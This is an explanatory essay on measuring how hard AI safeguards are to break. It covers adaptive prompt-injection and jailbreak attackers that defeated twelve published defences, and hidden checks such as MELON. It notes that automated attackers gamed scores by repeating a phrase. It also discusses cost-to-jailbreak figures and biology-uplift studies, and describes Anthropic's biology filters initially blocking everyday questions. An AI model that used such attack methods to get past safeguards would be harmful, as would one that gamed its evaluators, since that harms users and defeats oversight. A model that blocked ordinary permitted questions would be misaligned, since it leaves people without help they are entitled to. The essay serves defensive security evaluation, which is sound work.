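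If a red team downloads 500 published jailbreaks and the filter blocks 495 of them, the filter may still do poorly against new attacks, because its developers could have trained it on the same list. AI companies also patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. For that reason, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them.

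A fixed list of attacks can make even an undefended model look safe. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it acts against its own user. A standard injection never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, which had no added defence, but a program that revised the injected text after each failure succeeded in 75% of cases.

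That program is an adaptive attacker, meaning it studies the defence and changes its attack to suit it. Adaptive attackers, whether people or software, repeatedly try attacks, check how close each came to succeeding, and base their next attempts on the most promising ones.

### What the attacker knows

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key has to be secret, because users can easily change it. By the same principle, the company's filter should still work when attackers know its design. They can learn about it from former employees or published papers, and a patient attacker can infer a lot by probing the filter.

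Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model:

- **Full access.** The attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each change to the input affects the output.
- **Outputs with scores.** The attacker also sees the probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs.
- **Outputs only.** The attacker sees the finished answer, as an ordinary chatbot user does.

Anyone can get full access to an open-weight model. But access is separate from knowledge of the design, since an attacker who sees only a model's answers may still have read the developer's paper.

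Keeping a defence secret can add little protection, as MELON, one of the defences in the study, shows. It relies on a second check that is hidden from the attacker. On one model, an automated attacker with no information about the check still succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find text that passed. When the researchers gave the attacker details of how MELON works, its success rate rose to 95%.

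### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), whose authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences of four kinds. The team attacked each defence with the methods they thought most likely to work, using plenty of computing power.

| Kind of defence | Success of weaker or fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
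|---|---|---|
| extra instructions to the model (3 defences) | as low as 1% | 95–99% |
| training the model on known attacks (3) | 2% for one of them | 96–100% |
| separate filters (4) | 0–28% | 71–94% |
| hidden checks (2) | near zero for one of them | 95% for one, every case for the other |

The defences faced different tasks and models, so the table can't rank them. The researchers checked the successes by hand, because an automated attacker sometimes finds a way to score well without achieving anything. One learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase.

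The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program tried, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This favours the people because many of them could try each scenario, while the program got only one run of up to 800 queries. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The result is a good reason to hire a varied group, but weak evidence that a single expert outperforms software.

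Automated attackers have also improved since then. In February 2026 AISI announced one that finds universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. These are methods that work on most harmful requests in a field such as biology. That July, *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had used an automated attacker to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection and had decided not to release the attacker. Anyone testing a model hardened in this way should use a different attacker, since the model has already been trained against the first.

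### What a buyer learns when everything breaks

A company comparing two filters may object that an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited tries defeats every filter, so the company learns little when both fail. Kaur makes this point about attacks that work equally well on good and bad safeguards. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether each defence was effective and did not study how hard it was to break.

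The objection is sound if the test report contains only the word "broken". But the study's detailed results do show differences between defences. On GPT-5 Mini, one of the defences that add instructions cut the search program's success rate from 75% to 47%. MELON left the rate almost unchanged at 71%, but the typical successful attack took 110 queries instead of 58. In the competition, one in nine submissions worked against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without MELON, and only about one in 250 with it. (Against GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, MELON didn't help at all.)

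A buyer can therefore ask how much effort it takes to make a safeguard fail. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) criticises plain success rates for ignoring this effort, and instead measures the time to the first jailbreak within a fixed budget. The measurement has to include attacks that fail. With the added instructions on GPT-5 Mini, the median successful attack took about 74 queries, but more than half of all cases had no jailbreak after 800 queries, so the median for all cases is over 800.

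Cost to failure also doesn't measure how a safeguard affects ordinary work. PIGuard resisted attacks best of the four filters, but it cut the share of normal tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

### Hours of expert work

AISI's red team measures how long its experts need to break a model's safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the team's leader said this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart, which matches the 40-fold difference in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The team broke every system, so a pass-or-fail test would have shown no progress.

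The time an attack takes also depends on the request. Davies said the team needed about 5 hours to get one model to help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes to get it to help with other kinds of harm. Publishing one figure for a whole model hides this difference.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic paid outsiders to find ways around a new version of its own filters. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious flaw, which took one person 30 hours to find. Nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight of the test's forbidden questions.

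The 30 hours cover only the one person who succeeded. Dividing everyone's hours by that single success gives 1,736 hours per serious flaw, but an estimate based on one event is very uncertain. If flaws turn up at a constant rate, the true average could plausibly be from about 300 to 70,000 hours.

The comparison with Anthropic's older filters is uncertain too. Attacks on those filters revealed 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts, almost four times the new rate. But even at the old rate, a test of 198,000 attempts would find one flaw or none about 12% of the time.

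The results also depended on who the attackers were. The paid outsiders again found no universal jailbreak for an earlier version of the filter, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The first group's failure was therefore not a reliable guide to what stronger attackers could do.

### Estimating the number of attempts from a small sample

When an attacker can easily make many attempts, a tester can count attempts instead of hours. As with pass@*k*, an average success rate gives a poor forecast when some requests get through much more easily than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecast that allows for these differences. Its measure, Budget@τ, is the number of attempts per request that an attacker needs to succeed on a share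 τ of harmful requests.

The tester first makes *n* attempts on every request and records how often each one works. From the spread of these counts, the method estimates a number α, which describes how quickly the blocked requests run out. If *u* is the share of requests still blocked after *n* attempts, then

Budget@τ ≈ *n* × [*u* / (1 − τ)]^(1/α).

Suppose 10% of requests are still blocked after 200 attempts each, and the tester wants to know when the attacker will reach 95%. If α is 0.8, the answer is 200 × 2^1.25, or about 476 attempts. If α is 0.4, it is about 1,130. (One sentence in the paper describes the effect of α the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

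Feng and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, with 159 harmful requests and an attack that randomly alters the text. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted that the attacker would need 466 attempts to reach 95%. The actual number was 484. Their two other published predictions were less accurate, one 19% too high and the other 12% too low.

The forecast can also change which attack a tester should worry about. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations worked less often on the first try than a model trained to write jailbreaks. They had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt, so a tester who allowed only one attempt would have picked the attacker that was weaker over repeated attempts.

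The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it describes an attacker who keeps trying variations and learns nothing from the failures. The assumed spread of success rates fitted only 9 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and scoring method, and the remaining errors tended to be underestimates of the attacker's success. If more than 5% of requests can never get through, the attacker never reaches 95%, but the basic formula still gives a number. Feng and colleagues tried the method on only one set of requests and two fairly weak models. If a safeguard blocks every attempt in the sample, there are no successes from which to estimate α.

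### The price of a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, have a way to estimate the cost of an attack even when no attack succeeds. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations of 67 known techniques on leading models. They imagined an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and keeps those that work on at least half. The attacker then tests those on about a hundred requests and stops at the first that works on at least 75%. The expected cost depends on the price of a query, the number of combinations the attacker has to try, and the number of queries used on each.

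| Model | Average cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; at least $14,200 per field |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; at least $14,200 per field |

The last two figures are statistical floors. If a jailbreak exists among such combinations, Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that this attacker would need to spend at least that much to find it. Grok 4.5 also reached the floor in biology, but a jailbreak for each of the other four fields cost between $102 and $206.

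The prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and picks combinations at random. An amateur would first have to build or obtain the software, while an expert would need far fewer tries. When an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations by hand, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one field, compared with 6% of the random ones.

More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so an adaptive attacker might spend less than $14,200. Two months before their test, AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard, and it works well as one, because a model that fails for $58 needs better safeguards whatever a stronger attacker might do.

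### Matching the attacker to the decision

A developer deciding whether a safeguard's design is sound should assume the attacker has full knowledge of it, but a company estimating its losses once the safeguard is in use should limit the attacker to what the attacker profile allows.

| | Is the design sound? | How much loss is likely in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | the full design, including the code | what the attacker could find out |
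| Access | the most that any attacker might get | the same as the attacker would have |
| Effort | until the red team runs out of ideas | the attacker's time and money, including the cost of replacing blocked accounts |
| Result to report | each weakness and what it took to find | the chance of success within the budget, and the cost of the first success |

The company with the chatbot can do both tests in its two weeks. It gives two members of the red team the filter's code and lets the other four use only the public chatbot. The groups must not talk to each other, because nobody can forget the design after learning it. In a hypothetical result, the first group finds a universal jailbreak after 40 hours, while the other four work 80 hours each and find none.

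With no success in 320 hours, the company can be 95% confident that people with this skill and access need at least 107 hours on average to succeed, if their hourly chance of success stays constant. At $100 an hour, that is about $10,700, slightly more than the skilled criminal's $10,000 budget. But the jailbreak found with the code cost $4,000. The filter may keep that criminal out while its design is secret, and the company should fix the weakness before somebody leaks the design.

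The company must also consider how many people would use a jailbreak once someone finds it. If the first attacker spends $10,700 and posts the method on a forum where 500 people copy it, the cost comes to about $21 per person. To estimate its losses, the company needs to know how quickly it would notice and block a shared jailbreak. It can measure this by having the red team use its own jailbreak from several ordinary accounts and timing how long detection and blocking take.

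## Choosing whether to overestimate or underestimate the threat

The company with the chatbot can now estimate what a jailbreak would cost an attacker. It still doesn't know whether anyone dangerous will spend that much, so it has to guess how much protection to buy. If it underestimates the threat, it launches with a weak filter, and the people harmed may never have used the chatbot. If it overestimates the threat, it wastes money and turns away customers who asked harmless questions.

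The person who makes this choice seldom bears the consequences of both errors. A hospital manager who cuts the security budget saves money this year, while patients bear much of the harm if someone steals their records. A security officer has an incentive to overestimate the threat, because people remember a breach but rarely ask whether last year's defences were necessary.

### When protection is worth its cost

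Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *C* the cost of protection, and *L* the loss that protection would prevent. Going without protection costs *pL* on average, so protection is worth buying when

*p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose a company could spend $2 million on a stronger filter that would prevent a loss of $50 million. The filter is worth buying if the probability of a real threat is above 4%. If the company puts that probability at 10%, it should buy the filter without further testing, because the expected loss of $5 million is more than the $2 million cost.

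*L* includes only the losses that the protection would prevent. If the filter stops half the harm, *L* falls to $25 million and the threshold rises to 8%. The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A company that would bear only $5 million of the $50 million has a private threshold of 40%, so refusing to buy the filter may make sense for the company even when everyone else needs it.

A test can change the decision by changing *p*. The next table compares a hard test, which uses a strong stand-in attacker, with an easy test, which uses a weak one. The figures are invented and assume that the tests cost nothing.

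| | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| share of real threats it catches | 90% | 50% |
| false alarms when there is no real threat | 20% | 5% |
| probability of a real threat after a clean result | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| probability of a real threat after an alarm | 33% | 53% |
| average cost if the company protects itself only after an alarm | $1.04 million | $2.69 million |

To see where the 1.4% comes from, imagine 1,000 companies in the same position. The threat is real at 100 of them, and the hard test misses 10 of those. It also gives a clean result at 720 of the other 900. Of the 730 companies with a clean result, 10, or 1.4%, face a real threat. The easy test misses 50 real threats and gives 855 correct clean results, so the probability of a real threat after a clean result is 50 out of 905, or 5.5%.

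The company can do without the filter after a clean result on the hard test, but not after a clean result on the easy test, because 5.5% is above the 4% threshold. It would also buy the filter after an alarm, so the easy test can't change its decision. Trusting the easy test would cost an average of $2.69 million, compared with $2 million for buying the filter without testing.

Easy tests are still useful. An alarm from an easy test is more convincing than one from a hard test, because a threat that even a weak attacker can carry out is probably real. If the company had started from a probability below about 7%, a clean result on the easy test would have been enough.

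The formula already accounts for one error being worse than the other, so nobody needs to exaggerate the probability as well. Suppose an analyst thinks the probability is 1% but reports 2% to be safe. The department head doubles it again, and so does the director. The company then buys protection against an 8% threat, though nobody thinks the probability is that high. It is better to keep the description of the threat separate from the decision about how much of it to stop, as with the nuclear regulator's official attacker.

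### The case for overestimating

Releasing a dangerous open-weight model can't be undone. Suppose a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, but the developer withdraws it quickly enough to limit the preventable loss to $10 million. Spending $2 million on protection is then justified if the probability of danger is above 20%. If the model is open-weight and the full $50 million is at stake, the threshold is 4%. A 10% probability of danger would justify the protection for the open-weight release but not for the hosted one.

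Rapid progress is another reason to lean high, because tests tend to notice a danger late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a set of tests that reports the highest level of danger it has managed to detect. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, and their estimate trails the truth by three months of progress on average, the chance that they have noticed a crossed threshold *t* months later is

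1 − e^(−*t*/3).

That is 63% after three months and 90% after almost seven. But the model assumes that tests never raise false alarms. It is therefore a good argument for better tests, and it can't be used to decide how many false alarms to accept.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang's capstone on attacker profiles). *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) had already made much the same point, but with an exception in principle for attackers who are worse than the testers at getting a model to do dangerous work. Krueger's statement is therefore too strong when the attacker is a lone amateur targeting a hosted model.

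When the possible loss is enormous, testing can rarely justify doing nothing. If $2 million of protection would prevent a loss of $1 trillion, it is worth buying whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.0002%. Starting from 10%, the company would need six independent clean results in a row on the hard test to get below that threshold. Tests by the same team with the same software are likely to miss the same things. With stakes this high, it makes more sense to ask which safeguards prevent the most harm for the money than to keep testing whether the threat exists.

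### Anthropic's precautionary safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, although it hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes filters that watch for a narrow class of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, so Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for these protections.

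The decision was sensible in that it let Anthropic practise with the safeguards before a mistake was likely to be disastrous, and left it free to remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Anthropic also admitted that the filters might sometimes block legitimate questions.

By February 2026 the next threshold was in doubt as well. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of it, partly because the model still made critical errors when it helped experts in a trial. But in the model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests, Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out the threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". One reason was the company's limited understanding of attackers, which it attributed partly to a lack of access to restricted information. Better elicitation can't fill that gap in the attacker profile.

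In the September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It held, "with some uncertainty", that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. So the need for protections, which Anthropic could only suspect in 2025, had become real with a newer model about a year later. This suggests that the early practice was worthwhile, though it doesn't prove that Opus 4 itself needed the protections.

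If the formula includes a filter's benefit, it should count only the traffic the filter covers. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the biology filters were missing from contractors' exchanges with Anthropic's models for 11 months.

### What too much caution costs

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model sooner. Requests that triggered a filter went to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

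Far fewer than five percent of users are dangerous. Suppose 100 sessions in a million come from people who want to build a weapon, and the filter catches all of them. If the filter interrupts 40,000 of those million sessions, 399 out of every 400 interruptions affect someone harmless.

The filters affected biologists much more than the average suggests. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that they at first blocked almost all questions about biology, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules and cut these interruptions by about 85%, while still restricting fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic evidently judged that most of the original blocks weren't worth the inconvenience. But the 85% measures only the convenience gained. To measure any loss of safety, Anthropic would also have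 to compare how many dangerous requests get through the old and new filters.

Caution can also weaken defenders. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. A hospital outside that group had to look for flaws in its own software with a more restricted tool. Criminals couldn't use Mythos 5 either, but they can turn to open-weight models that are a few months behind and have no filters. By September Anthropic had loosened some of its restrictions, and Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for flaws.

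False alarms also wear people out. Two thirds of the alarms in the hard test above are false. If tired managers ignore half of all alarms at random, the test in effect catches 45% of real threats instead of 90%, and the average cost rises from $1.04 million to about $3 million. The company would then do better to buy the filter and skip the test.

Some people also gain from making the threat look large. In 2025 MIT's Sloan School of Management published a working paper, written with the security company Safe Security, that tied about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. MIT withdrew it after security researchers objected, including Kevin Beaumont, who said it labelled nearly every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence. The withdrawal doesn't show that the true share is small. But a hospital that believed the figure might have bought a product for detecting AI attacks before it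 had working backups, which help against ransomware whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### How much AI helps novices with biology

Two studies from February 2026 seem to support opposite choices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 biology novices hard questions and computer tasks from eight tests. Participants could use several leading 2025 models in the AI condition and only ordinary web search in the other. They had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

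The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as high. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably overstates how well novices with AI perform relative to experts.

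The study may understate the threat, because the models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help. An attacker who copied the models' answers might have done better than the novices. But the scores also overstate the threat in one respect, because an attacker needs to know which answers to trust. Even when novices with AI were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. AI also gave no measurable advantage on a task where everyone had received the key scientific paper, perhaps because finding the paper was the hard part.

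In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI for eight weeks. Their tasks together resemble the steps for making a virus. The models' safety filters were off.

| Result | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
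| completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

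This trial was an easy test in the sense of the earlier table. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks with AI, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose a reader gave each possibility a 10% probability before the trial, and such a trial raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The negative result lowers the probability to 7.0% for a doubling and 3.1% for a tripling. With a 4% threshold, the reader could dismiss the tripling but not the doubling.

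The models have also improved since. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. One task began with choosing the right DNA fragments on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong fragments, and only 29 went on to use the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% rather than 21%.

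The models gave wrong advice that 2026 models no longer give, so a new trial could well find a larger effect. Some of the people who chose the wrong fragments might have failed in the lab anyway, so the 41% is an upper bound. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The two studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares them, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. A tester estimating how well a novice could plan should expect a large gain. For laboratory work, the 2025 evidence supports a modest gain, and it is already out of date. Multiplying a novice's chance of building a weapon by four would be wrong, because a good plan is only one of the things the novice lacks.

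Planning studies can disagree with each other too. In the Amazon-led study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with slight technical training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing which writers had used AI. Some of the AI-assisted plans earned expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over web search only for radiological weapons. They recommend setting the criteria for such a finding in advance, so that a developer can't lean toward overestimating or underestimating the threat after seeing the scores.

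The choice of comparison also matters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model with the existing Kimi K3 rather than with web search. This is a fair way to estimate what one more release adds, but it would show no added danger if both models were equally dangerous. The trial was also small, had no laboratory stage and produced no statistically significant result, so it can't rule out much.

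### Twice as many software flaws

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports more than 100,000 software flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

The doubling of recorded flaws can make the threat look larger than it is, because a recorded flaw was usually in the software already, and finding it gives the maker a chance to fix it. But the steady share that attackers exploit is no reason for calm, because the same share of a doubled total means about twice as many exploited flaws. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws include about 1,400 that attackers use, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. The number for 2026 may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the most recent flaws.

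Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of AI discoveries, and another 4,866 that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. A red team that imitates a current attacker should therefore be free to use known flaws that haven't been fixed.

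The hospital can use the 1.4% to decide which flaws to fix first. Suppose installing a fix costs $500 in staff time. If the hospital knows nothing else about a flaw, the chance that an attacker will use it against the hospital is at most about 1.4%, and probably far lower, because most attacks hit somebody else. The fix is worth installing urgently only if the flaw could cause a loss of more than about $36,000. A flaw in the patient records system could easily cause a loss that large, while a fix for the canteen's menu display can wait for the monthly update. The 1.4% no longer applies to a flaw once attackers start using it.

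### The PHP emergency

On October 21, 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to write working attacks before website owners could install the fixes.

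The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). One immediate harm was that readers couldn't use the sites normally. The benefit is much harder to see. By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

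The absence of mass attacks doesn't show that the precaution was unnecessary. There may have been none because so many owners reacted quickly, or because attackers were slower than people feared. The decoys prove that the attack worked against an unprotected server, but they don't show how many real sites it would have reached. Investigators could learn more by comparing sites that stayed fully open and installed the fix late with similar sites that limited access.

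The owners also had to decide with what they knew on the day. Suppose closing a site costs $50,000 an hour and a break-in would cost $30 million. Closing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above about 0.17% per hour. Once the owner has installed the fix, that chance drops sharply and the site should reopen. Caution was easy to justify here because the closure was brief and reversible, and the owners knew what would allow them to reopen. A developer that blocks biology questions until someone proves its model safe can't foresee when it will lift the block.

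### When to report a range

A tester often writes for several readers with different thresholds for buying protection. Suppose the tester thinks the probability of a serious attack is between 1% and 9%, with an average of 5%. If the report gives only the 9%, to be safe, a clinic with a threshold of 6% will buy protection it doesn't need. If it gives only the 1%, a company with a threshold of 4% will go unprotected. If it gives the whole range, a reader whose threshold is 12% can see that protection isn't worth buying, and a reader whose threshold is 0.5% can see that it is, without waiting for a better estimate.

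A reader whose threshold lies inside the range should use the average if the decision can't wait, so the company with the 4% threshold would buy the filter. If the decision can wait, the reader can also use the range to estimate the value of a better test. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and a study could establish which. Buying the filter now costs $2 million. After the study, the company would buy it only in the 9% case, and would accept an average loss of $500,000 in the 1% case. Its average cost would fall to $1.25 million, so the study is worth up to $750,000 if the result arrives before any attack.

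Ranges can also mislead. The biology studies give one range for answering questions and another for laboratory work, and merging them into "somewhere between no help and seven times" would hide their most useful finding, that AI's effect differs between the two. When a capability evaluation supports only a minimum, such as "at least 5%", the decision-maker has to add a margin and state its size.

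Giving a single high estimate of the threat instead of a range makes most sense when a mistake would be irreversible and the decision can't wait for better evidence. When a precaution is expensive and a hosted model can be withdrawn, a central estimate with an early retest is usually better. Either way, the tester should publish the unadjusted estimate next to the cautious one, so that the next person doesn't add a second safety margin.
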